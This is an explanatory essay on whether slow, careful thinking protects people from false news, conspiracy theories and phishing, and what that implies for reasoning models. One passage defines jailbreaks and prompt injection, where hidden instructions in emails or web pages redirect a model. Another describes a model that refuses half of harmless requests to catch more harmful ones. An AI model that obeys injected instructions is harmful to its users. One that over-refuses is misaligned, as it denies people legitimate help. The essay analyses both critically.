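# Does deliberation protect against manipulation? The human evidence and what it implies for reasoning models

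## What deliberation and manipulation mean for people and for reasoning models

Deliberation is slow, effortful thinking that can check or replace a first response. Manipulation is an attempt to get someone to believe or do something through deception, pressure or arguments that only seem sound. Examples include false news stories, emails that imitate a bank and sales pitches built on a bad inference. Psychologists have run many experiments on whether people who stop and think are harder to manipulate. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which raises the question of whether any protection deliberation gives people would extend to these models.

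That depends on what thinking actually does for people, and psychologists agree about this less than the popular version of their theory would suggest.

### Fast and slow thinking

Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the dual-process account famous. In this account, intuition produces a first response quickly and with little effort. Deliberation is slower, uses attention and memory, and may override the first response or leave it unchanged. People often keep their first response because deliberating takes effort, and on this account many errors of judgement come from doing so.

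The standard illustration is a short arithmetic problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind almost at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2x = 0.10 and the ball costs 5 cents. Most people get this wrong, although it takes only secondary-school algebra. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) gave 4,407 people a version about a drill and a hammer, and 67% gave the tempting answer while 26% gave the right one.

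A phishing email, which imitates a trusted sender to obtain passwords or money, works similarly. The logo encourages people to comply quickly, but those who look more carefully can notice the odd sender address.

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that people who correctly answer 5 cents to the bat-and-ball problem usually reach that answer by intuition, rather than by thinking of 10 cents first and then correcting themselves, as the textbook account has it. He rejects the assumption, which he calls exclusivity, that only deliberation can produce the better answer. If that assumption were right, preventing people from deliberating should eliminate most of the right answers. But in a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll that De Neys cites, such restrictions lowered accuracy on a range of classic problems only from 62% to 52%.

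More direct evidence comes from the two-response design, in which people answer once under time pressure and mental load and then again with time to think. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021), in *From bias to sound intuiting*, used it with bat-and-ball problems in two experiments, each with a trained and an untrained group. Before the training, participants were wrong both times on 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the group. Of the trials that ended in a right answer, about half to nearly four-fifths had been right from the start. Deliberation corrected a wrong first answer on only 1% to 8% of trials.

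The training consisted of two or three short explanations of why 10 cents is wrong and 5 cents is right. Afterwards, the trained groups' first and final answers were both right on 41% and 52% of trials, while corrections of a wrong first answer stayed at 8% and 10%. So the explanations had mostly changed what people thought of first, and the change lasted at least two months. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) used the same design to test something closer to manipulation, a question with a false premise: "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" (It was Noah.) They concluded that the traditional account needs revising for such questions too.

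Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick, who put the bat-and-ball problem to more than 73,000 people across 59 studies, remain unconvinced that most right answers are intuitive, according to Nick Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*. In Byrd's own recordings of people thinking aloud, the share of right answers that came without reflection ranged from about 20% to 80%, with bat-and-ball at the high end. *When Type 2 Processing Misfires* raises the separate possibility that some apparently sound intuitions about probability problems are responses to a conspicuous surface feature, such as an extreme percentage, that happens to point to the right answer in the standard test items. This seems the more worrying doubt for anyone interested in fraud, because a forger controls the surface features.

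The remaining dispute is largely about how often people get the right answer by deliberating rather than by intuition, which probably varies with the task. The answer affects what we can infer when a careful person resists scams. That person may be checking every email, or may have learnt what a real bank's emails look like. If the resistance comes from what they have learnt, telling a novice to think harder will not help much.

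There is also a puzzle about what sets deliberation going. A mind that had to work out the deliberate answer in order to notice that intuition disagreed with it would already be deliberating. De Neys gets round this by supposing that intuition can hold several competing responses at once, each with a strength between 0 and 1. With two responses of strength I1 and I2, uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I1 − I2|

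and deliberation starts when U passes some threshold. Suppose "10 cents" has a strength of 0.8 and "5 cents" a strength of 0.7. Then U is 0.9, and the person probably stops to think. If "5 cents" has a strength of only 0.1, U is 0.3 and the person probably answers and moves on. The formula is a sketch and these strengths are invented, but it has an uncomfortable implication. A message that arouses one strong response and no rival produces little uncertainty, so the reader may never get as far as thinking about it.

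Even once deliberation starts, it may not favour the truth. People can use it to suppress a tempting response or work out a new one step by step, but De Neys notes that they also use it to find arguments for the response they already lean towards. In motivated reasoning, where people reason towards the conclusion they want, the extra effort can also go into finding such arguments.

### What the Cognitive Reflection Test measures

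Frederick built the bat-and-ball problem and two others like it into the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) in 2005. The score is simply the number of right answers, and researchers use it to measure how readily someone checks a first response. One of the other items asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. (The tempting answer is 100 minutes; the right one is 5.)

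The trouble is that these are all sums. A high score may reflect a habit of checking or a facility with numbers.

Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, tried to separate reflection from calculation by sorting wrong answers into the tempting error and all other errors. Anyone who avoids the tempting error has shown some reflection, even if their answer is wrong. The share of the remaining answers that are correct measures calculation. In this analysis, numerical ability accounted for the test's power to predict good decisions, and reflection added nothing beyond that.

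Meyer and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion nine years later, although two of them, Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel, had previously argued that the CRT is just a maths test. They compared an eight-item CRT with eight ordinary maths questions of similar difficulty. Scores on the two correlated strongly, at 0.75, but the CRT predicted everything they measured better than the maths test did, except numerical skill, which it predicted less well. It explained 16% more variance than the maths test in beliefs about evolution, religion, the paranormal and profound-sounding nonsense, 30% more in preferences about risk and delay, and 38% more in performance on trick questions that involve little or no maths.

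They then told people which items they had missed and let them try again. Average scores rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight. The revised scores were more like those from a maths test, in that they correlated more strongly with numerical skill and less strongly with risk preferences and performance on trick questions. This would be expected if the original test measures whether people notice an error unprompted, because people who are told about their errors no longer have to notice them.

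The later study is larger and has the better comparison, so it seems fair to treat the CRT as a real if impure measure of reflection. But Meyer and colleagues concede that their strongest claims rest on a statistical correction for measurement error. And given the correlation of 0.75, a study that links CRT scores to spotting fraud without also measuring numerical skill cannot show whether reflection or numerical skill explains the link. Familiarity with the questions is also a problem. In their first experiment, Boissin and colleagues had to drop 15 of their 99 participants because they already knew the bat-and-ball problem and its answer.

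### How a reasoning model reasons

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. A model that must reply to the bat-and-ball question with only a number has to produce its answer in the first few tokens. If it first writes "let the ball cost x", it computes the later tokens, including the answer, from text that includes that line. This written working is called the chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce an extended chain of thought before its answer, and "deliberation" in a model means that text.

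Much of the training is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a checking program or another model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that text like that in the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. For a maths problem, the score usually depends on the final answer. If rechecking a step or starting again by another method leads to right answers more often, the model does it more, without anyone programming the habit in.

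The training procedure therefore favours chains of thought that help the model score well, but it does not guarantee that they accurately describe what determined the answer. Training on maths and code rewards the model for catching mistakes in its own working, which is not obviously the same skill as distrusting someone else's text.

Developers also train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to redirect what the model does. Prompt injection is more like phishing than a jailbreak is, because the attack arrives inside ordinary-looking material. A jailbreak usually comes from the user and is often more like a confidence trick or a clever argument.

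### Telling discernment from suspicion

Someone who distrusts every email will never fall for a phishing email. Such a person is hard to fool in one sense, but has no ability to tell genuine from fraudulent. Psychologists separate the two with measures from signal detection theory, and Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019), in *Email fraud*, apply them to phishing. The hit rate is the share of phishing emails that a person flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine emails that the person wrongly flags. From these come two numbers:

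d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −0.5 × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.20) is about −0.84. d′ (read "d-prime") measures discrimination, or how well someone tells the two kinds of email apart. It is zero for a person who flags both at the same rate. c measures response bias, a general leaning toward or against flagging. It is zero when there is no leaning and negative when the person leans toward flagging.

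Someone who flags 80% of phishing emails and 20% of genuine ones has d′ = 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and c = 0. A second person, who flags 95% of phishing emails and 49% of genuine ones, has d′ = 1.645 + 0.025 = 1.67 and c = −0.5 × (1.645 − 0.025) = −0.81. The second person is more suspicious but no better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones. The table adds a third person, who is better at it.

| Reader | Phishing flagged | Genuine flagged | d′ | c |
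|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 95% | 49% | 1.67 | −0.81 |
| More discerning | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |

Some of the research can't separate care from suspicion, because a reader who suspects every email would score highest on a test made up entirely of phishing emails. Jones and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Yan and Gozu in which people told to take their time identified more phishing emails than people told to answer at once. The set contained no genuine emails, so extra care and extra suspicion would have produced the same result. Jones and colleagues used 18 phishing emails and 18 genuine ones in their own test.

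The same arithmetic applies to models if we replace phishing emails with harmful requests and flags with refusals. A model that refuses more of everything matches the second row. Its developer can truthfully report that it now blocks 95% of harmful requests instead of 80%, but it also refuses half of its users' harmless requests. It has not become better at telling the two apart, though refusing more may still be sensible where a single miss would do great harm.

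Many studies of false news count believing a true headline as a hit, so in those studies a negative c indicates credulity.

### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers have used three methods to test whether deliberation protects people, and Kelley, Hurley-Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Analytical reasoning reduces internet fraud susceptibility*, used all three in one series of studies on fake websites.

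In the first study, which was correlational, 299 British adults rated real and fake versions of six well-known sites and then took the CRT. Such studies are cheap and can use realistic material, but people who score well on the CRT differ from others in numerical skill and probably in much else. Their first impressions may be better, as well as their reasoning after reflection.

Another of their studies restricted thinking by putting people under time pressure. Other researchers give participants something to memorise while they answer. Because the experimenter decides who is hurried, differences in background should even out. But hurrying people takes away more than deliberation. Jones and colleagues allowed one group five minutes for 36 emails, a little over eight seconds each, and some people will not have finished reading in that time. Researchers also can't be sure that a restriction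 has stopped all deliberation, as De Neys admits of the two-response experiments. Even without these problems, the results would show only what people lose when they think less than usual, not whether they would gain by thinking more.

That requires experiments that encourage thinking, through instructions, prompts or training. Kelley and colleagues primed some participants to think analytically and others to follow their intuition. This comes closest to the practical advice to stop and think, but telling people to be careful also hints that there is something to catch, so it may shift their response bias (c) without changing their ability to discriminate (d′). People also do not always use the help they are given. In the studies that Byrd summarises, nearly half of online participants stuck with 10 cents as their answer to the bat-and-ball problem even after experimenters told them it was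 wrong.

Each approach has a counterpart for models. Researchers can compare models that reason at length with models that don't, cut the chain of thought short, or allow and instruct a model to reason for longer. The last two are much easier to do with a model than with a person, because the experimenter can often set the amount of reasoning directly and ask the same question again.

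## Does thinking longer reduce belief in false news and conspiracy theories?

Psychologists have two theories of how deliberation affects belief in political news, with opposite predictions. On the classical account, people believe false stories because they don't stop to check them against what they know, so more deliberation should reduce belief in them. On the rival account, which is due mostly to Dan Kahan, people deliberate in order to defend their own side, so a reflective partisan should be more likely than a careless one to believe a false story that flatters their party.

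For headlines the classical account has done better, although the effects are modest. For conspiracy theories the results are much messier.

### Reflective people and false headlines

Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Lazy, not biased*, compared the two accounts using the CRT. In January 2017, about 800 Americans rated the accuracy of 15 true and 15 false headlines, each laid out like a Facebook post with a picture and a source. Some false headlines favored Democrats (one claimed a court had cleared the way to remove Donald Trump), some favored Republicans (one claimed Hillary Clinton had been drunk on election night), and some were not political. Participants then took a seven-item CRT. Four of the items involve no arithmetic, so numerical skill should matter less than it does with Frederick's original three arithmetic questions.

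People with higher CRT scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones. The correlation was 0.27, and the link held after adjusting for age, gender, education and conservatism. In a second study of 2,644 people, the correlation was 0.22. Squaring these figures suggests that CRT scores account for about 5% to 7% of the variation in how well people did this, so many reflective people could still believe false headlines.

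The results did not support Kahan's prediction of a positive correlation between CRT scores and belief in falsehoods that favor one's own side. Among Clinton supporters judging pro-Democrat falsehoods, the correlation was −0.25 in the first study. Among Trump supporters judging pro-Republican falsehoods, it was −0.08 in the first study, too small to distinguish from zero, and −0.14 in the second. *Hungarian, lazy, and biased* repeated the first study on a representative Hungarian sample and also found that more analytic supporters of both the government and the opposition were better at spotting false stories. According to *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, researchers have found the link between CRT scores and accuracy in many countries.

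Pennycook and Rand also found that people told true from false better when the headlines suited their own party, and they took this as further evidence against motivated reasoning. That inference is weaker. If a Republican adds half a point to the accuracy rating of every pro-Republican headline, true or false, the gap between the true and false ratings stays the same. A measure of discrimination therefore misses this kind of partisanship, which is a response bias. *When Does an Individual Accept Misinformation?* cites two reanalyses, by Rathje and colleagues and by Gawronski, who argue that the original work underestimated partisanship. Tom Stafford's light reanalysis of the same data is more favourable to the original conclusion. He also found that even the least reflective participants, when judging stories that went against their own side, could tell true from false to some extent.

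Like any correlation, this one might reflect other differences between people, such as how much they knew about politics. (Pennycook and Rand did check whether the reflective participants had simply seen the headlines before. Leaving out the familiar ones only reduced the correlation to 0.24.)

### Taking away the chance to think

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, used a two-response experiment to test whether thinking longer reduces belief in false news. They recruited 1,012 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each person judged 16 headlines that had circulated on social media. Eight suited Republicans and eight suited Democrats, and half of each group were true and half false. Participants answered yes or no to whether each headline accurately described something that had really happened.

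About 600 of the participants answered twice. They first memorised a pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid. Then the headline appeared, and they had seven seconds to answer while keeping the dots in mind. Seven seconds was the average time that 104 people in an earlier test took to read a headline, so participants had little time to think about it. Next they saw the same headline with no dots and no deadline, and gave a final answer. The other 400 or so answered only once and took as long as they liked. This second group was needed to check whether a hurried first answer affects the one that follows.

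When people had time to think, they believed fewer of the false headlines, while their belief in the true ones hardly changed. The interaction between a headline's truth and whether the answer was the first or the final one was b = 0.36, a difference in log-odds from a logistic regression. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose hurried readers believe 30% of false headlines and 65% of true ones. An effect of 0.36 would lower belief in the false headlines to about 23% if belief in the true ones stayed at 65%. In signal detection terms, d′ would rise from 0.91 to 1.12, meaning readers had become better at telling true headlines from false ones, and c would rise from 0.07 to 0.18, meaning they had also become slightly more suspicious of headlines in general.

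Participants believed headlines that suited their party more than those that didn't, and deliberation did not measurably change that gap (interaction b = 0.004, 95% CI −0.16 to 0.17). The confidence interval excludes a large partisan effect of deliberation but not a small one.

Before the main experiment, the researchers tried the same procedure with politically neutral headlines on 623 people. The improvement with thinking was, if anything, larger (b = 0.47).

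The group that answered only once, without time pressure, told true from false neutral headlines better than the others did even on their second, unhurried attempt (b = 0.23). The same was true of political headlines that went against the reader's own party. It seems that people anchored on their hurried first answer and didn't revise it enough. The comparison between first and final answers therefore probably understates the benefit of thinking for these headlines.

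Hurried people were less willing than the unhurried group to believe true headlines that were awkward for their own party. So deliberation did raise belief in some true news, which the paper's subtitle, "Deliberation reduces belief in false (but not true) news headlines", leaves out. Kahan's account would suggest the opposite effect for these politically awkward headlines.

High scorers on the CRT were already better at telling true from false in their hurried first answers, although their advantage grew once they had time to think. Part of the advantage behind the earlier correlations is therefore present before people deliberate much.

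Other researchers have since restricted thinking in different ways.

| Experiment | Restriction | Belief in false news | Belief in true news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bago and colleagues | 7 seconds to answer, plus a dot pattern to remember | Higher | Lower only for headlines awkward for the reader's party |
| Sultan and colleagues (2022) | 6 seconds to answer | Higher | Lower |
| Shevchenko and colleagues | 7 seconds to read, unlimited time to answer | Higher | No clear change |
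| Puebla and colleagues | A five-digit number to remember, no deadline | No clear change | No clear change |

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, used the time limit without the memory task and paid people a small bonus for each right answer. Among the 760 people they analysed, accuracy was 72.7% with unlimited time and 69.6% with six seconds. Each person judged 32 headlines, so the time limit led to about one extra mistake per person on average. Accuracy fell for both true and false headlines, and people's general tendency towards disbelief did not change. The time limit did not detectably reduce the advantage of high CRT scorers, which again suggests that the CRT measures more than the willingness to spend a few extra seconds.

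Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) studied 110 people outside the laboratory in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*. For two weeks, participants received three phone notifications a day, each with a new item from a major news outlet. The researchers left some items unchanged, had GPT-4 paraphrase others, and had it insert a falsehood into the rest. Participants rated the likelihood of each item from 1 to 5, giving true items an average of 3.61 and false ones 2.63. A seven-second limit on reading raised the ratings of false items by about 0.2 points and had no clear effect on those of true items, even though participants had unlimited time to choose a rating.

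This is the most realistic of the four experiments but the hardest to interpret as evidence about deliberation. If a false detail sits inside an otherwise genuine story, someone who has only seven seconds may never reach it. They would then be rating a story that looked true as far as they had read.

The one null result comes from Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*. They asked 634 people at Chilean universities, nearly all of them students, to judge 32 headlines about COVID-19, half of them while remembering a five-digit number. Remembering the number did burden people, since they recalled fewer digits and took longer to judge the headlines. But they accepted 9.2% of the false headlines while remembering the number and 8.4% otherwise, a difference that could easily be chance.

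Puebla and colleagues warn against reading too much into this result, because the task was so easy (d′ was about 2.8) that there was little thinking to disrupt. Participants who were remembering a number also took about 0.7 seconds longer per headline, so they may have made up for the distraction by slowing down, which participants in the time-limit experiments couldn't do.

### Thirty-one experiments together

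The largest analysis is *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, by Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024). They selected 31 American experiments from 4,666 search results. In each experiment, people judged whether headlines were true. The researchers fitted a single signal detection model to the raw data, 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people, rather than averaging the published results. People were right about 68% of the time and did not lean towards belief or disbelief overall. The table shows how several factors related to discrimination and to response bias, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. In this model a positive bias means a leaning towards calling headlines true, so it has the opposite sign to c.

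| Factor | Discrimination | Leaning towards "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic thinking (CRT score) | 0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) | −0.19 (−0.26 to −0.12) |
| Headline suits the reader's politics | 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.20) | 0.29 (0.22 to 0.37) |
| Analytic thinking × suits politics | 0.04 (−0.06 to 0.14) | 0.16 (0.09 to 0.24) |
| Age | 0.38 (0.29 to 0.47) | −0.19 (−0.24 to −0.14) |
| Education | 0.07 (0.00 to 0.13) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.14) |

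Analytic thinkers were better at telling true from false, and it was the largest effect on discrimination among these factors. They were also more suspicious in general. The two estimates combine in a way that is worth working through. Better discrimination pushes belief in true headlines up and belief in false ones down, by half of 0.66 each, and the suspicion pushes both down by 0.19:

true headlines: +0.33 − 0.19 = +0.14

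false headlines: −0.33 − 0.19 = −0.52

Readers with higher CRT scores believe false headlines a good deal less and true headlines only slightly more. Bago, Rand and Pennycook saw a similar pattern when they gave people time to think.

The third row of the table shows what Sultan and colleagues call motivated reflection. People are more likely to believe headlines that suit their politics, and this bias is stronger in analytic thinkers. Kahan's account predicts this pattern, which Pennycook and Rand's measure of discrimination could not have detected.

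It doesn't rescue the stronger claim that reflective people are easier to fool with flattering falsehoods. Moving one unit in the model towards more congenial headlines adds 0.16 to the −0.52 above and leaves about −0.36. Analytic people still believe congenial falsehoods less than other people do, just by a smaller margin. They do worse with true headlines that go against their politics, where subtracting 0.16 from +0.14 wipes out the small advantage altogether. (These are rough sums from average estimates, and they ignore the small and uncertain effect of 0.04 on discrimination.)

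Sultan and colleagues recommend treating motivated reflection with caution. The effect is small, and some studies with large representative samples have failed to find it. In their earlier time-pressure experiment, it appeared when people had unlimited time but was no longer clear when they had six seconds. This might mean that partisans need time to reason their way to a convenient answer, but the difference between the two conditions was too uncertain to support that. When Bago, Rand and Pennycook changed how much people could deliberate, the effect of partisanship on their judgments did not change. These findings may fit together because analytic people bring more political knowledge, or firmer opinions, to every headline they read, however long they spend on it. The best-known evidence for another explanation, that people use their reasoning to defend their political views, comes from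 Kahan's experiments on "motivated numeracy", in which people good with numbers seem to use their skill selectively.

Partisanship has a sizeable effect on belief, even if motivated reflection has a small one. The review *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation* concludes that the tendency to favour evidence for one's existing beliefs predicts susceptibility more strongly than cognitive reflection does.

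### Conspiracy theories

Most false headlines in these experiments are short, and many are obviously absurd, whereas a conspiracy theory usually comes with a story, motives and some odd facts that seem to need explaining. People who score higher on reflective thinking tend to believe such theories less. In *Reflective thinking predicts lower conspiracy beliefs*, Yelbuz, Madan and Alper pooled 145 samples and found an average correlation of −0.189, which corresponds to less than 4% of the variation in belief.

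Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2022), in *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?*, then used their two-response design to see whether deliberation was responsible. In the first of two studies, 1,028 people read about nine events that have attracted famous conspiracy theories, including the moon landings, the assassination of John F. Kennedy and the death of Princess Diana. For each event, participants read one of three texts and rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100. The official version of Diana's death described a drunk driver going at twice the speed limit. In the conspiratorial version, MI6 staged the crash for the royal family. The third version, which the researchers called a refutation, raised doubts about the official story without offering another, for example by asking why the journey to hospital took 26 minutes.

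People agreed more with the official accounts than with the conspiratorial ones, but deliberation had no detectable effect on this gap. It was about the same whether people had to answer quickly or could take as long as they wanted (b = 0.06 standard deviations, interval −0.06 to 0.18).

This has at least two possible explanations. Many people made up their minds about the moon landings long ago, and another minute's thought is unlikely to change them. The time pressure was also weak. The texts were long, so the "fast" group had 31 to 62 seconds for each, which is enough to do some thinking.

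The second study, with 1,000 people, dealt with both problems. It used more obscure theories, such as the claim that environmental terrorists blew up the Deepwater Horizon oil rig to stop offshore drilling. Participants read the background to each event at their own pace, and the fast group then had about 15 seconds to read the explanation and respond. This time deliberation did widen the gap between official and conspiratorial accounts, by 0.16 standard deviations.

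But the benefit was very uneven. Participants had earlier answered two questions about their general outlook, such as whether small groups secretly manipulate world events, and the researchers split them into quarters by their answers. Deliberation widened the gap by 0.50 in the quarter least inclined to believe in conspiracies and by 0.38 in the quarter most inclined. In the middle two quarters, the estimates were 0.10 and −0.01, neither distinguishable from zero.

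Nobody had predicted this result. Deliberation should have helped everyone if it makes people more accurate, or helped sceptics and made believers less accurate if it brings people's judgements closer to what they already believe. Bago and colleagues suggest that the people in the middle may not care much whether such things are true. That seems plausible, since someone who ticks "not sure" to get through a survey won't use extra time to think much about the question.

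These results are tentative, though. The researchers had not originally planned to split participants into quarters. Most participants scored fairly high on the conspiracy questions, so the bottom quarter were sceptics mainly by comparison with the rest. When the researchers compared each person's first and final answers instead of comparing separate groups, they found an overall benefit in the first study but not the second, the reverse of the expected pattern. That analysis still showed a greater benefit at the two extremes.

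Deliberation also had no detectable effect against the texts that only raised doubts. The estimate was 0.06 in both studies, and neither was clearly different from zero. This may matter more in practice than the results for full conspiracy theories. A reader can find the claims about motives and means far-fetched in a theory that MI6 killed Diana, but a list of unexplained details offers nothing in particular to reject, and thinking about it for longer might just mean dwelling on the details.

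### Getting people to think more

All of these experiments took time or attention away from people. There is less evidence that thinking more than usual helps them.

For several years the main support came from Swami, Voracek and colleagues (2014), in *Analytic thinking reduces belief in conspiracy theories*. They tried to prompt analytic thinking without telling people to think carefully. In one experiment, 112 people unscrambled sentences, which the researchers expected to have this effect. In two others, with 189 students and 140 members of the public, some participants read material in a hard-to-read font, on the theory that people think more carefully when reading takes effort. The researchers reported less belief in conspiracy theories afterwards in all three experiments, including theories about the July 2005 London bombings in the last one.

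Većkalov, Gligorić and Petrović (2024), in *No evidence that priming analytic thinking reduces belief in conspiracy theories*, repeated two of these experiments with larger samples. Their study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before they had any results. Belief in conspiracy theories did not fall in either the sentence task, with 302 people, or the difficult-font experiment, with 488. FORRT, which keeps a public record of replication attempts, lists this as the only replication of the original paper and records it as failed.

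In the failed replications, the sentence task and the font did not make people think more analytically either, so the replications could not test whether extra deliberation reduces belief in conspiracy theories. They do, however, remove the best evidence that it does. Bago and colleagues also point out that all the items in the original experiments were conspiracy theories, so a general rise in scepticism would have produced the same results.

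Martel, Pennycook and Rand, in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, took a more direct approach, telling some people to rely on emotion and others to rely on reason. False headlines seemed more believable to the emotion group than to the reason group or to a control group given neither instruction. The difference from the control group fits the time-pressure experiments, in which people also did worse when something kept them from thinking as much as they normally would.

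A less demanding approach is to get people to think about accuracy when they decide what to share. In a typical accuracy prompt, researchers ask someone to judge whether a single unrelated headline is accurate, then show them posts they might share. In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation* (2022), Pennycook and Rand pooled 20 experiments by their own group, with 26,863 participants. The prompts reduced people's stated willingness to share false headlines by about 10% compared with control groups. If 30% of people were willing to share a false headline without a prompt, about 27% would be willing after one.

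Researchers outside the original team have had more trouble reproducing the effect of accuracy prompts. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden tried to repeat an early experiment on COVID-19 headlines in *How accurate are accuracy-nudge interventions?* (2021) and found no effect in their first 701 participants. After adding another 882, they found a small one. Accuracy prompts probably help, but only a little. They cost almost nothing, so even a small benefit could be worthwhile on a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

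The prompts may not work by making people deliberate. People share things for reasons other than believing them, and a prompt may just remind them that they care about accuracy. Other results also show that willingness to share news doesn't always follow belief in it. In Pennycook and Rand's 2019 studies, reflective people were less willing to share both false and true headlines, so they were barely more discriminating in what they shared. In the phone experiment, the reading limit made false news more believable without changing how willing people were to share it.

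Anyone testing such a measure also has to check whether it only makes people more suspicious in general. Sultan and colleagues cite Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, who analyzed one intervention that seemed to help people spot misinformation and found that it had only made participants more inclined to call everything false.

### Thinking needs something to work with

Deliberation helps with a headline about Hillary Clinton but not with claims about the moon landings, and it helps only some people with a claim about an oil rig. The most likely explanation is that people who stop to think mostly consult what they already know. More time gives them a chance of catching a false claim only if they know something that contradicts it.

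For each of the 44 political headlines in their two studies, Pennycook and Rand calculated how belief varied with CRT scores, separately for Clinton and Trump supporters. They compared the results with plausibility ratings that other people had already given the headlines. People with higher CRT scores believed implausible headlines less and plausible ones more, regardless of how well the headline suited their party. Reflective readers therefore seem to judge how likely a story is from what they know about courts, elections and politicians. This works well against stories invented to go viral, because those tend to be far-fetched, but it could presumably miss false stories written to be believable rather than to attract attention.

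Conspiracy theories are harder to evaluate because few people have the relevant knowledge. One claim in the text about Diana is that someone had her body embalmed to falsify any pregnancy test. A reader who knows nothing about embalming or what happened at the hospital would have little basis for judging this claim, even after thinking about it for an hour.

People's existing beliefs can also be wrong. Bago and colleagues describe their earlier experiment on climate change, in which deliberation led people who accepted the scientific consensus to think better of information supporting it, but had the opposite effect on climate sceptics. Both groups were checking the information against their existing beliefs, which is sensible if those beliefs are sound.

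In the six experiments that asked about familiarity, people were also much more likely to call a headline true if they thought they had seen it before, whether or not it was true. The effect was 1.03 on the scale used in the table above, more than three times that of political congeniality. In the time-pressure experiment by Sultan and colleagues, it was slightly stronger among people with unlimited time. People who search their memory and vaguely remember seeing a false story may become more convinced that it is true.

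The results for age and education fit the explanation reasonably well. Older people were better at telling true news from false, and Sultan and colleagues suggest that accumulated knowledge is one possible reason. Years of schooling made no clear difference, but a degree in an unrelated subject is not much help in judging whether a politician really said something.

The explanation doesn't account for why deliberation helped the people most inclined to believe in conspiracies, unless they know more about the events than the people in the middle do. It is also inferred from comparing experiments in which deliberation helped with those in which it didn't. None of these researchers gave some participants the relevant facts, withheld them from others, and then varied how long both groups could think.

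## Does careful thinking protect people from scams?

A scammer has to get money or a password from the target, while someone who invents a headline only needs readers to believe it. The scammer can also control what the target learns, set a deadline and answer objections as they come up. In experiments with fake emails and websites, deliberation still seems to help a little, much as it does with headlines. Accounts from people who have lost money fit this finding less well, because some of them thought about the offer a good deal.

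### Judging emails and websites in a hurry

Jones and colleagues had 224 students and university staff rate each of 36 emails on a scale from "definitely phishing" to "definitely legitimate", with cash prizes for the best scores. People who had five minutes for the whole set reached an average d′, a measure of how well they distinguished phishing from legitimate emails, of 1.00. Those who worked at their own pace took 10 to 15 minutes and averaged 1.19. For someone with no bias toward either answer, these scores correspond to getting 69% and 72% of the emails right, a difference of about one email in 36.

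Kelley and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect of time pressure with websites. In their study, 202 British adults looked at screenshots of real and fake versions of six sites, including Amazon, PayPal and Lloyds Bank, and rated each from 1 (definitely real) to 7 (definitely fake). A person's score was their average rating of the fakes minus their average rating of the real sites, so someone guessing would score about 0 and someone certain and correct about every site would score 6. Hurried participants had 5, 10 or 15 seconds per site, depending on their age, while people in an earlier study had taken 20 to 33 seconds on average. The hurried group scored 1.89 and the unhurried group 2.54.

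Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, gave 170 people in China 16 short scenarios, half of them fraudulent. The time limit for each scenario was the average time the unhurried group had taken, rounded up. Although this limit was fairly generous, people under time pressure were worse at telling the fraudulent scenarios from the others.

| Experiment | Measure | Unhurried | Hurried | Difference in standard deviations |
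|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, emails | d′ | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Kelley and colleagues, websites | Rating gap, fake minus real | 2.54 | 1.89 | 0.42 |
| Lyu and colleagues, scenarios | d′, apparently summed over two kinds of scam | 2.49 | 1.70 | 0.43 |

The last column divides each difference by how much individuals vary, which makes the three experiments roughly comparable. The effects are modest but consistent. All three experiments included genuine items, so the unhurried groups were not just more suspicious.

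Lyu and colleagues also compared scams that offered a gain, such as an unexpected prize, with scams that threatened a loss, such as trouble with an account. Time pressure made people worse at judging the threats but had no clear effect on how well they judged the offers. The researchers suggest that an unexpected prize is a strong sign of fraud, which people notice however little time they have. Account warnings have no such obvious sign, and real banks send them too. The study used only four fraudulent scenarios of each kind, so the result could partly reflect the particular scenarios chosen.

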